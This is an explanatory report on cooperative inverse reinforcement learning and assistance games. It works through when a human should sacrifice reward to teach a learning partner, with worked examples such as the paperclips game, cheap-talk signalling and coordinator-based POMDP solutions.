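# When it pays to act informatively rather than optimally in isolation in a cooperative game with a learning partner

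## The game, and what acting optimally in isolation means

An assistance game models two agents who work for the same payoff when only one of them knows what the payoff rewards. The informed agent is usually a person, and the other is a robot or software assistant that has to infer her goal from what she does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the model the form that most later work uses, and motivates it with the example of making coffee. A person who makes her coffee efficiently while a robot watches teaches the robot poorly. She would teach it more by explaining the steps and showing it where the spare supplies are and what to do when someone leaves the pot on the heating plate. The robot could ask about the button with the steam symbol, or try making a cup under her guidance, even if the first one is undrinkable. All of this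 delays the coffee, and whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much coffee the robot will make later.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called their model cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), though later authors mostly call it an "assistance game". It is closely related to the "hidden-goal" model that Fern and colleagues published in 2014, which treated the person as a part of the environment for the assistant to predict. In CIRL, the person is a player who chooses her actions with the robot in mind, which is what makes it possible for her to have a reason to teach it.

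### The parts of the game

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistance game in Minecraft, the video game in which players build things out of blocks. The human has a house in mind, and an assistant (the *partner*, from here on) helps her build it without having seen the plan. Their game has all the parts of the 2016 definition:

- A set of world states, S. A state records which block fills each cell of an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, where the two players stand and what they carry.
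- A set of actions for each player, A^H for the human and A^R for the partner. In Minecraft both can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, but in other games the two sets differ.
- A transition distribution, T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), which gives the probability of each next state once both players have acted.
- A set Θ of possible reward parameters. One of them, θ, is the true one, and only the human sees it. Here θ is the plan of the house, and there are about 10^400 possible plans.
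- A reward function, R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), which pays both players the same amount. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns +1 and each wrong one −1.
- A common prior, P₀(s₀, θ): a probability distribution over starting states and reward parameters that both players know before they start.
- A discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its face value. With γ = 0.9, a point ten steps from now is worth about 0.35. A low γ counts against teaching, because the benefits of teaching come late.

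Play begins with a random draw of s₀ and θ from the prior. The human sees both, and the partner sees only s₀. At each step, both players observe the current state and choose an action. They receive the same reward, and each sees what the other did. The world then moves to a new state, with θ unchanged. In later papers, the human often moves first. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, the partner sees the human's action before choosing its own, so her action can give the partner information even in a single round. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, keeps that order but allows θ to change between rounds.

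In the 2016 definition, the partner's policy (its rule for choosing actions) can depend on the states and actions it has seen, but not on the rewards. If the partner could observe the rewards, it could learn θ by trial and error, and the human's behaviour would matter much less. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues do let the assistant see the reward of each round, so their learning problem is somewhat different.

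The score of a pair of policies is the expected discounted sum of rewards, averaged over the prior. The optimal pair has the highest score the two players could achieve if they could agree on everything before the human learns θ.

### Belief, best response and equilibrium

To illustrate the remaining terms, consider a smaller game in which the partner has to brew either coffee or tea. Both players get 1 if it brews what the human wants and 0 otherwise. The partner initially assigns a 60% probability to the human wanting coffee.

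That probability distribution over θ is the partner's *belief*. After each human action a, the partner updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) P(θ) / Σ P(a | θ′) P(θ′), where the sum runs over every θ′ in Θ.

Say the human takes out a mug, which she does 90% of the time when she wants coffee and 30% of the time when she wants tea. The partner's belief that she wants coffee rises to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12), or about 82%. Most of the difficulties in this subject come from the factor P(a | θ), which is the partner's model of how the human picks her actions. The partner cannot update at all without such a model, and with a different one it would draw a different conclusion from the same action. Because both players know the prior, the human can do this calculation too if she knows which model the partner uses, and so predict what each of her actions would lead it to believe.

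A *best response* is the policy that earns the most given the other player's policy. The partner's best response to the human just described is to brew coffee after a mug and tea after a glass.

In an *equilibrium*, each policy is a best response to the other. If the choice of cup carries no penalty, a human who follows "mug for coffee, glass for tea" and a partner that interprets the cups that way are in equilibrium and earn 1 every time. The reverse code is also an equilibrium. A human who always takes a mug and a partner that always brews coffee are in equilibrium too, because neither can gain by changing alone, but they earn 0.6 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a shared payoff does not by itself bring two players to a good equilibrium, and they leave to future work the question of how two independent players arrive at matching policies.

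People are not perfectly consistent, so researchers usually model them as *Boltzmann-rational*. A Boltzmann-rational agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β sets how strongly she favours the better action. If a mug is worth 2 and a glass 1 to someone about to drink coffee, she chooses between them at random at β = 0, takes the mug 73% of the time at β = 1, and takes it 99% of the time at β = 5.

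The formula has an odd side effect, which *LESS is More* (2020) illustrates with a walker who can go left or right. With one path on each side, equally good, the model gives each a probability of one half. If two more equally good paths are added on the right, the probability of going left drops to a quarter, though the left path hasn't changed. Anyone who applies the model therefore has to decide which actions count as different. For this reason, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, whose example has two players stacking blocks, treat placements that differ only in position or compass direction as one action.

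### Inverse reinforcement learning and the isolation assumption

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and tried to recover the reward function from it. The answer is rarely unique. Every policy is optimal when the reward is zero everywhere, for example, so behaviour alone cannot rule out that the person cares about nothing. Ng and Russell proposed heuristics for choosing among the candidates. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) instead combined a prior with the expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions. The partner's belief in an assistance game is also a distribution of this kind.

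Any such method needs a behavioural model, a rule that connects what people want with what they do. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that most current IRL algorithms assume the person is optimal, is Boltzmann-rational, or maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. It adds that data from real people differ observably from data generated under these assumptions.

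All of these models share a more basic assumption, that the person acts as if nobody were learning from her. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the learner in classical IRL as a passive observer who cannot influence the expert. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this person a "solipsistic" expert, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call her behaviour "demonstration by expert". Her actions are *isolation-optimal*, meaning they earn her the most if she ignores their effect on the partner's belief. She may be superb at the task, but she isn't trying to show anyone how to do it.

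This assumption is good for some uses. Biologists have used IRL to study animal behaviour, and an animal presumably doesn't care whether the biologist gets the right answer. But the assumption can be harmful when a person is working next to a robot that is trying to help her, because she has a stake in what the robot learns.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give a very small example. The players are building one of two shapes and have stacked two blocks. If the goal is an L, the next block can go on top or at the side, and both are equally good. If the goal is the other shape, the block must go at the side. Suppose the human wants the other shape, but the partner starts with a belief of only 1/4 in it and assumes she always acts optimally in isolation. She puts a block at the side. Someone building the other shape would always do this and someone building an L would do it half the time, so the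 partner's belief in the other shape rises to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.375), which is 0.4. The partner still thinks an L is more likely and finishes the L. If she had put the block on top, the partner would have been certain of the L. Neither move gets her the shape she wants, and the same holds whenever the partner's starting belief in that shape is below 1/3. Assuming a more rational human doesn't help, since the calculation already assumes a perfectly rational one. It would help if the partner allowed for the possibility that she chose the block to inform it.

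### Two flaws in using IRL for alignment

The simplest way to use IRL to make a machine do what people want is to watch people, infer their reward function and have the machine maximise it. *Post mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective on LessWrong, describes the most ambitious version, which is to run IRL on a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and then train an AI on whatever reward function results.

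Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in the idea. The first is that a robot that watches someone in the morning will infer that she wants coffee, and if it adopts her reward function as its own, it will want coffee for itself, which is no use to anyone. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximising reward *for the human*, which it gets better at as it learns her reward function. The assistance game does this by having a single reward function.

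The other flaw, which the coffee lesson shows, is harder to fix. Explaining, pausing and pointing things out are inefficient ways to make coffee, so a model that is based on efficient behaviour can't account for them. If the human opens a cupboard only to show the robot where the spare filters are, an IRL algorithm has to treat this as a mistake or as evidence that she values opening the cupboard.

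If the human's policy is isolation-optimal, the partner's best response is still to infer her reward by IRL and act on the result. But the two policies need not form an equilibrium, because in some games the human does better with an IRL partner by giving up a little reward to be more informative. The next section works through an example.

### Why a shared payoff produces teaching and learning

The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the partner a reason to learn, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, even though the definition of the game requires neither. The human's payoff includes the rewards from the partner's later actions, which depend on its belief, so she benefits if that belief is right. In the brewing game, acting on a 60% belief earns the partner 0.6 on average, and knowing what she wants would earn it 1, so it should be willing to give up as much as 0.4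 to find out, whether by waiting, watching or asking. Laidlaw and colleagues add that the assistant has no incentive to deceive, since its payoff depends on the true θ and not on the human's approval of its actions.

There is some experimental support for this. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained two neural networks together on a 5 × 5 grid with ten objects of two classes. The task was to collect every object of one class. Only one agent, the "principal", knew which class, and the training rewarded nothing except joint success. In one version every move by the principal cost 0.4:

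| Who helps the principal | Joint reward | Part due to the principal |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| An assistant that has to infer the class | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| An assistant that knows the class | 4.0 | 0.0 |

The learning assistant closed most of the gap to the informed one. The last column is consistent with a principal that moves just enough to reveal its target class and then leaves the work to the assistant. When the principal's moves carried no penalty, the gain was much smaller, 4.6 with the assistant against 4.0 for the principal alone. In another experiment, people playing the principal also scored significantly higher with a trained assistant than without one.

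So teaching and learning can appear without anyone setting them as goals, at least on a small grid between agents that trained together. The experiment is weaker evidence that the principal gives up reward to inform its partner. Picking up the right object reveals the class anyway, so these scores don't show whether the principal is signaling deliberately or just doing ordinary work that happens to be informative.

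### Optimal teaching and principal-agent models

Researchers on *optimal teaching* look for the examples that best train a learner. Cakmak and Lopes, for instance, had a teacher choose the starting points of expert demonstrations to leave the learner with as little uncertainty as possible about the reward function. In an assistance game, the learner's knowledge is only a means to earning reward, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe efficient learning as a property that emerges from good play. A teacher whose only aim is to reduce uncertainty will keep teaching however much reward is lost, and will teach things that make no difference to what the learner does. The informed agent in an assistance game should stop as soon as the partner's remaining doubts no longer affect its actions, or affect them too little to justify the reward lost by teaching. For example, if the partner will boil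 water for both coffee and tea, the informed agent gains nothing by telling it which one she wants before the kettle is on.

*Principal-agent* models, from economics, also have two parties who know different things, such as an employer and an employee. But the employee has his own desires, so the employer must design incentives that make it worth his while to serve hers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that with artificial agents the misalignment comes entirely from the difference in information, because people could program in the correct reward function if they could write it down. This strong claim assumes that a machine will pursue whatever objective its designers give it. Within the game, that assumption holds by definition. Both players earn the same reward, so the human gains nothing by misleading her partner, and the partner can take her signals as honest.

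The honesty is lost when the payoffs change. Mao and colleagues give the example of a car and a pedestrian at a crossing, who both want to avoid a collision but are heading for different places. Even a fully cooperative robot can face dishonesty if it serves several people. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches several humans choose among options and then maximises the sum of their payoffs. Each human has a motive to exaggerate her preferences to pull the robot towards her favourite option. A misleading choice lowers her own reward when she makes it, which at least partly deters her.

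## Working out whether an informative action pays

An informative action pays when the reward it gives up now is smaller than the reward it adds later by improving what the partner does. To compare the two amounts, call the human's isolation-optimal action a₀ and a more informative one a₁, and let b₀ and b₁ be the beliefs the partner would hold after seeing each. The human should choose a₁ if

r(a₀; θ) − r(a₁; θ) < γ [V(b₁; θ) − V(b₀; θ)]

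On the left side, r is the immediate reward of an action, so the difference is what she loses by not doing the best thing for herself right now. The right side is the gain in later reward, where V(b; θ) is the discounted reward the two players go on to collect if the partner acts on belief b while the true reward parameter is θ. The factor γ appears because this reward starts one step later. If the two actions also leave the world in different states, V must include that effect.

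For example, in the brewing game from the previous section, the partner starts with a 60% belief that the human wants coffee, so it brews coffee if it learns nothing. A human who wants coffee gains nothing by showing it, even with an action that raises the belief to 99%, because the partner would brew coffee anyway. A human who wants tea gets 0 if the partner learns nothing, and 1 if she can bring its belief in coffee below 50%. With γ = 0.9, she should be willing to give up anything less than 0.9 for an action that does this. An action that only brings the belief down to 51% is worth nothing to her, unless she can follow it with another.

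Information that changes no later action is worth nothing, however much it shifts the partner's belief, so the size of the shift is a poor guide to whether teaching is worthwhile. The human has to work out what the partner would do after each action she could take, and then what those responses are worth to her.

### The paperclips-and-staples game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a game that is small enough to solve by hand. The two players make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The human acts once while the partner watches, then the partner acts once on its own, and the game ends. There is no discounting. Each player has three options:

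| | Only staples | Some of each | Only paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human makes | 2 staples | 1 of each | 2 paperclips |
| Worth | 2(1 − θ) | 1 | 2θ |
| Partner makes | 90 staples | 50 of each | 90 paperclips |
| Worth | 90(1 − θ) | 50 | 90θ |

The human makes two items whatever she does. The partner makes 100 items if it splits its effort and 90 if it specialises, so splitting produces more value when the two products are worth nearly the same.

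The partner doesn't know θ, but rewards here are linear in θ, so the expected reward of any option depends only on the mean of the partner's belief about θ. If the mean is m, the partner expects 90(1 − m) from making staples, 50 from making some of each and 90m from making paperclips. It should make staples if m is below 4/9, paperclips if m is above 5/9, and some of each in between. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version of this for games in which a partner first watches and then acts alone. Once the partner has stopped learning, it does best by maximising the average of the reward functions it still considers possible.

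Now suppose the human acts optimally in isolation. She makes two staples if θ is below 1/2 and two paperclips if it is above. At exactly 1/2 all three options are worth the same to her, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have her make one of each. A partner that knows she behaves like this can do inverse reinforcement learning in its head:

- After two staples, θ could be anywhere from 0 to 1/2. The mean is 1/4, so the partner makes 90 staples.
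- After two paperclips, the mean is 3/4, and it makes 90 paperclips.
- After one of each, θ must be 1/2, and it makes 50 of each.

This is the partner's best response to her policy. The remaining question is whether her policy is also a best response to the partner's.

If she makes two staples, the partner makes 90 more, and the pair earns 92(1 − θ). If she makes one of each, the partner makes 50 of each, and the pair earns 1 + 50 = 51. She is indifferent between these when

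92(1 − θ) = 51, so θ = 41/92, or about 0.446.

She should make staples when θ is below 41/92, or about 0.446. By the same argument with the products swapped, she should make paperclips when θ is above 51/92, or about 0.554. From 41/92 to 51/92, she does best by making one of each, although in isolation she would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

When θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so she gives up 0.02 by taking the informative action. After seeing two staples, the partner would make 90 more staples, worth 45.9. After seeing one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more. The informative action therefore raises the pair's total from 46.92 to 51.

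This case also shows why the human has to value the partner's actions at the true θ. After two staples, the partner believes that θ averages 1/4 and expects its 90 staples to be worth 67.5. Staples are clearly the better product for most humans who make two of them, but the human with θ = 0.49 knows that she is an exception and that the 90 staples will be worth less than her partner expects.

An informative action may not pay even when the partner would benefit from knowing more. At θ = 0.445, a partner that knew θ would split its effort, but it would gain only 0.05 (50 instead of 49.95), while the human would give up 0.11 to tell it. She should therefore make her two staples and let the partner make a slightly worse choice.

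### Why the two policies form an equilibrium

The human's new policy doesn't change the partner's best response, so her own best response also stays the same and the pair is in equilibrium. If the partner knows that she makes one of each for θ between 41/92 and 51/92, then after two staples it will believe that θ is between 0 and 41/92, with a mean of about 0.22, and will still make staples. After one of each, the mean is 1/2, and the partner will still split its production between the two.

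A partner that wrongly assumes isolation-optimal behaviour would do equally well. If it saw the human make one of each, it would be certain that θ is exactly 1/2, which is false for nearly every human who makes that choice. But it would then make 50 of each, which is what she wants. The human exploits the way it interprets her, and its false belief doesn't lower the reward for either of them. In other games such a belief can do harm, and a later section covers partners that need to interpret informative actions differently.

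From this example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues obtain the result they call Theorem 3. Write π^E for the isolation-optimal policy and br(π) for the best response to a policy π. There are games in which

br(br(π^E)) ≠ π^E.

Read from the inside out, the formula describes a human who acts optimally in isolation, then the partner's best response to her, and then her response to that partner. This last response is not always the policy she started with. So a designer who builds the ideal partner for experts who act as if they were alone may give those experts a reason to act differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach quickly, at some loss of immediate reward. The theorem alone cannot confirm this prediction about how people behave.

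The theorem is an existence claim, so one game is enough to prove it. It doesn't show how common such games are or how much the human gains in them. One reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper, criticised the mathematics of the proof in the supplement. The example doesn't depend on that proof, because the arithmetic above is enough to check it.

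### How much the informative action is worth

The paper gives the range of θ and the 0.49 case, but no average gain. The averages in the rest of this subsection were calculated for this report from the paper's payoffs.

With isolation-optimal play, the pair earns 92 times the larger of θ and 1 − θ. That larger value averages 3/4, so the average payoff is 69. Informative play changes the outcome only when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, which is about 11% of cases. The gain is 5 in the middle of that range (51 instead of 46) and falls linearly to zero at both ends, so it averages 2.5 within the range. Over all cases, the gain averages about 0.27, which raises the average payoff to about 69.27. If the partner knew θ from the beginning, the average would be about 69.28.

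Informative play removes about 98% of the regret relative to playing with a partner that knows θ, but that regret was only 0.28 out of 69, or 0.4%. The gain is small because most humans in this game have a clear preference, and the action that is optimal in isolation already gives the partner all the information it needs. The benefit goes to the minority who are nearly indifferent. At θ = 0.5, the pair would lose about a tenth of its payoff if the partner interpreted a choice of two staples as a clear preference for staples.

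A human can also teach too much. To explain how the partner updates its belief, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues briefly consider a human who makes one of each whenever θ is between 1/3 and 2/3. The partner would respond to her just as before. Her policy earns only about 68.11, less than the 69 from isolation-optimal play, although it sounds more helpful because it divides the possible values of θ into three equal parts instead of two. A human with θ = 0.35 clearly prefers staples, but if she makes one of each, her partner also makes a mix, which is worse for both of them than making only staples.

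The stakes on each side matter as well. Suppose the human's output is h times as large, so that she makes 2h items in all, while the partner's output stays the same. Her indifference point then comes from (2h + 90)(1 − θ) = h + 50:

| Human's output multiplied by | She makes some of each for θ between | Share of cases | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.446 and 0.554 | 10.9% | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.455 and 0.545 | 9.1% | 0.23 |
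| 100 | 0.483 and 0.517 | 3.4% | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.498 and 0.502 | 0.5% | 0.01 |

As her own output grows, the range shrinks towards 0.5, where she loses nothing by acting informatively. Discounting the partner's work has the same effect. At γ = 0.01 that work counts for a hundredth as much, so the range is the same as when her own output is a hundred times larger.

If the partner's stake grows instead, perhaps because it will repeat its task many times after one lesson, the range widens, but never beyond 4/9 to 5/9. Outside those limits, the partner would specialise even if it knew θ exactly, so the human has nothing useful to teach it.

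### Whether the players need different abilities

The human and the partner in this game have different options. Another NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked whether the theorem depends on that difference, and what happens if both have the same body and abilities.

In the paperclips game, the informative action has no value when both players face the same decision with the same options, because the action that is best for the human is also best for the partner, which can simply copy her. If the partner, like the human, can make only two staples, one of each or two paperclips, it never does strictly better by making one of each. It therefore only needs to know whether θ is above or below 1/2, which it can infer from the human's isolation-optimal action. If the human instead has the partner's larger machine, she will make 50 of each whenever θ is between 4/9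 and 5/9, because that is optimal in isolation.

A difference in scale alone does not change this. If the partner made 45 of each when it split its effort, it would have 45 times the human's output, but splitting would never be strictly better than specialising. The informative action is valuable in the original game because splitting is sometimes the partner's best option, and the partner can almost never tell when from the human's selfish behaviour.

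This problem can also arise when the partner has the same abilities as the human but starts from a different position. In a made-up example, three berry bushes stand in a row. The human stands between the left and middle bushes, and the partner stands between the middle and right ones. Each player can take one step left or right and pick berries from the bush there, and the bushes don't run out. The human goes first. Both players know that the left bush is worth 10. Of the other two, one is worth 8 and the other 2, but only the human knows which is which.

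In isolation she always goes left, because 10 is more than 8. A partner that expects this learns nothing and has to guess, so it earns 5 on average and the pair earns 15. More demonstrations wouldn't help, since she would go left every time. If she instead visits the middle bush whenever it is the good one, the partner can follow her there and otherwise go right, and it always finds the 8. She gives up 2 in half of the cases, an average of 1, and the partner gains 3, so the pair earns 17. If the partner knew everything, they would earn 18.

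The players don't need to agree on this code beforehand. A partner that assumes the human is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and cares only about her own berries will see a visit to the middle bush as a mistake. But that mistake is much more likely when the bush is worth 8 than when it is worth 2, so the partner becomes more than 99% sure that the middle bush is good. If she goes left, the partner leans slightly towards the right bush, at 53%, and goes there. The human can predict these inferences from the partner's model of her mistakes and use them to teach it.

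The navigation experiment of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which the next section describes, has the same structure. The human and the partner can make the same moves on a grid, but the partner starts its own task in a random position. Knowing the way to the best spot may not help the partner much if it starts far away.

An informative action can be worthwhile even when the human and her partner have the same action sets, as long as the partner will face decisions that the human does not face while it is watching her. This is common in practice, since people often want a machine for its ability to go places they don't or do things they can't.

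### When plain speech makes the sacrifice unnecessary

The human with θ = 0.49 gives up reward by making one of each because she has no other way to tell the partner to do the same, though telling it directly would be easier if she could.

Game theorists study this in *signalling games*, in which one player has private information and sends a message, and the other sees the message and chooses an action. If the message has no direct effect on either player's payoff, it is *cheap talk*. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, disagree with two assumptions they say other economists sometimes make: that communication generally leads to efficient outcomes, and that nobody will believe cheap talk.

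Whether an informative action pays depends mostly on how closely the players' interests agree. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, gives an example with an adviser who knows whether a quantity is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. The listener wants to choose a number equal to the quantity, while the adviser wants the choice to be 3/16 higher. Each player's loss is proportional to the square of the distance between the choice and the number they want. If the listener believed everything, an adviser who saw 0 would claim to have seen 1/4, since that puts the choice only 1/16 from her ideal instead of 3/16. Full honesty therefore cannot be an equilibrium, but it could be if she wanted a number at most 1/8 higher than the quantity, because she would then gain nothing by exaggerating.

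In an assistance game the bias is zero, so the human has no reason to mislead her partner. Wolitzky notes that when the players have common interests, there is always an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, reach the same conclusion for a version of the assistance game in which the human's message is a list of her choices between pairs of options. The robot estimates her preferences from the list and considers a change to the status quo, then makes the change, does nothing or leaves the decision to her. They find that an honest message is always her best one, with a reservation about people whose judgement is noisy. Such a person may be about to choose the option that is worse for her, and if she knows this, her best message in a single round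 can be one that leads the robot to the same mistake. Benavoli and colleagues expect honesty to be best when the game repeats, but leave the proof to later work.

In the paperclips game, the human would need only three words: "staples", "both" and "paperclips". After saying one of them, she makes whatever she likes best herself. If she says "both" when θ is between 4/9 and 5/9, the pair earns about 69.28 on average, as much as if the partner knew θ. The partner doesn't need to know the value of θ because it has only three options. Wolitzky makes the more general point that in many such games the sender needs no more messages than the receiver has actions.

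#### What the cost of a signal is for

The best-known signals in economics are expensive because that deters faking, which isn't a concern in a cooperative game. *Issues in Communication Game* gives Michael Spence's standard 1973 example of a worker who gets an education to show an employer that she is competent. If a diploma were free, incompetent workers would get one too. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) states the general principle that a signal works only if faking it leaves the faker worse off overall.

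Cheap talk conveys no information when every sender wants the same response. In the model of *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025), players are either normal or "bad", and bad players never cooperate, but both types want the other side to cooperate. Both would therefore use any message that made cooperation more likely, so the message wouldn't reveal the sender's type. If sending a message lowers one type's payoff slightly more than the other's, messages can become partly informative.

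Neither player in an assistance game has a reason to mislead the other, so a signal doesn't have to lower the sender's payoff to be credible. The human in the paperclips game gives up her 0.02 only because she has no way to communicate except through her work. For cheap talk to be informative, the response the sender wants must also depend on what she knows, as *Issues in Communication Game* points out. Assistance games meet this condition whenever there is anything worth communicating. If the partner's best action were the same for every θ, neither cheap talk nor any other way of informing the partner would be useful.

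#### Why people may still have to show instead of tell

Speech usually has a downside too, even if it only takes time. Benavoli and colleagues consider messages from the human that carry a penalty proportional to their length. If the robot leaves a decision to her, she has to send another message. A robot that is certain of her preferences then never consults her, even if she is perfectly rational, because her answer couldn't improve on what it was going to do. An uncertain robot consults her if the expected improvement makes up for the penalty. This is the same test as for an informative action, applied to a question. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a human who wants to remain in charge should not attach a penalty to her own messages to the robot.

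Even a fairly small penalty for speaking can make actions the better choice. In the paperclips game, if the human already uses informative actions well, a word can add at most 10/92, or about 0.11, to the reward. That maximum occurs at the edge of the range where she makes one of each. If the penalty for speaking is larger than that, she should never speak. At θ = 0.49 the limit is 0.02, the reward she gives up by demonstrating.

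Words also need a shared meaning, which a shared payoff doesn't supply. Wolitzky explains that every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the sender's messages are unrelated to what she knows and the receiver ignores them. It is much like the equilibrium in the brewing game where the human always takes a mug. Game theorists have rules for discarding implausible equilibria, but according to *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025), the standard rules discard none in cheap-talk games. Wolitzky describes a more hopeful result by Chen, Kartik and Sobel for the model with a biased adviser. If there is a tiny chance that the adviser simply tells the truth and a tiny chance that the listener simply believes her, then under some further conditions only the most informative equilibrium survives.

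Actions with consequences have the advantage that they can be informative before any convention exists. In the original paperclips game, making two staples is informative because people who like staples have a reason to make them. Babbling is therefore not an equilibrium in that game. If the partner ignored the human, she would have no reason to teach and would make whatever she liked best. Her choice would reveal which half of the range θ is in, so the partner would do better to stop ignoring her.

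Finally, the human may not be able to put θ into words. Three words were enough for three options, but the Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues has about 10^400 possible house plans. If all were equally likely, identifying one would take more than 1,300 yes-or-no questions. Assistance games are most interesting when people know what they want but cannot write it down. Someone like this can still say "more like this one", but she may have to build part of the house before her partner knows what "this one" refers to.

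### A checklist of cases where informing does not pay

The human should take the isolation-optimal action if any of these holds:

- The partner would do the same thing after either action.
- Her isolation-optimal action already shows the partner its best option, as when it faces the same decision with the same choices.
- The partner would change its action, but the improvement, valued at the true θ, is smaller than what she gives up.
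- Little of the partner's work remains, or she discounts it heavily.
- She can tell the partner in words that it understands, for less than the demonstration would cost her.
- The partner would ignore the informative action or draw the wrong conclusion from it.
- The partner will find out soon enough without her, for instance because it can see the rewards of its own actions.

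## Computing an informative policy

The paperclips game was easy to solve by hand because the human acts only once and the partner has only three replies. In a longer game, the calculation is circular because the human's best action depends on how the partner will interpret it, and the correct interpretation depends on what she would have done for every other value of θ. Improving one policy at a time can also get stuck in a poor equilibrium, like the one in the brewing game where the human always takes a mug, so an exact method has to search for both policies together.

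### An imagined coordinator

A *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP, is a problem in which several agents share a payoff but see different things. General algorithms for these problems take time that is doubly exponential in the size of the problem, because each agent has to consider everything the others might have seen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an assistance game is easier to solve because the only private fact is θ, which the human sees at the start. Both players see everything that happens afterwards.

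The proof uses a technique that Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis published in 2013. It introduces an imaginary coordinator that sees only what both players see. Because the coordinator doesn't know θ, it gives the human a rule that lists an action for every possible θ, and she takes the action listed for the true one. The partner has no private information, so the coordinator tells it directly which action to take. The coordinator then observes the human's action and updates its belief about θ.

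In the brewing game, the coordinator can give the human one of four rules: always take a mug, always take a glass, take a mug for coffee and a glass for tea, or the reverse. Suppose it gives her "mug for coffee, glass for tea" and sees her take a mug. It then knows that she wants coffee and tells the partner to brew it. There is no circularity now, because the rule the coordinator chose determines the factor P(a | θ) in Bayes' rule. The coordinator also avoids the poor equilibrium, because it can compare "always take a mug", which earns 0.6 on average, with a rule that earns 1.

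The coordinator is a single decision-maker that cannot see part of the state, so its problem is an ordinary POMDP, a standard model with many known algorithms. The hidden state is the world state together with θ, so there are |S|·|Θ| hidden states. In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state would also include everything each agent has seen so far. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for any pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same reward, so the coordinator's best policy gives the best pair.

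An optimal policy for a POMDP needs only the current belief, and the coordinator's belief about θ is the same as the partner's. There is therefore an optimal pair of policies in which the partner's action depends only on the current state and its belief about θ, and the human's action depends only on those and θ itself. The human can track the partner's current belief instead of remembering what she has already taught.

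Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes someone can program both players, which isn't possible when one of them is a person. They suggest that the solution might still help train people to be better teachers. It is also a useful benchmark, since no two independent players can do better on average than the best coordinated pair.

### What the coordinator has to search

The coordinator has few hidden states but a great many actions. Each of its actions combines a rule for the human with an action for the partner. If the human has |A^H| actions, there are |A^H|^|Θ| possible rules, and therefore |A^H|^|Θ|·|A^R| coordinator actions:

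| Human actions | Possible θ | Partner actions | Coordinator actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 125 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 15,625 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 48,828,125 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | about 480 trillion |

With five human actions, each additional goal the human might have multiplies the coordinator's options by five. A problem with ten possible goals and five moves for each player is tiny by the standards of robotics, but the coordinator must still choose among about 49 million options at every step of the game.

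### The modified Bellman update

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) shows how to remove the human's rules from the search. A *Bellman update* is the step in a planning algorithm that calculates the value of acting now from the values of the situations that may follow. The standard version requires a model, fixed in advance, of how the world will respond to each action. The human's behaviour can't be fixed in advance because it depends on what the partner plans to do. But when the algorithm evaluates a plan for the partner, that plan specifies the partner's reply to each human action, and the θ under consideration is also given. The algorithm can therefore calculate the human's best action instead of searching over her rules.

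The algorithm goes through these steps:

1. It starts at the end of the game and works backwards. At each stage it has a stock of partner plans for the rest of the game, and it has recorded the value of each plan for every combination of world state and θ.
2. It builds a longer plan by choosing an action for the partner to take now and, for each action the human might take, a plan from the stock to follow next.
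3. For each world state and θ, it calculates what each human action would be worth under this plan: Q(s, a^H) = Σ T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) α(s′), where s includes θ, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and α(s′) is the recorded value of the plan that the partner would follow after seeing a^H.
4. It assumes that the human takes the action with the highest Q. The value of the new plan in state s is the immediate reward plus γ times that highest Q.
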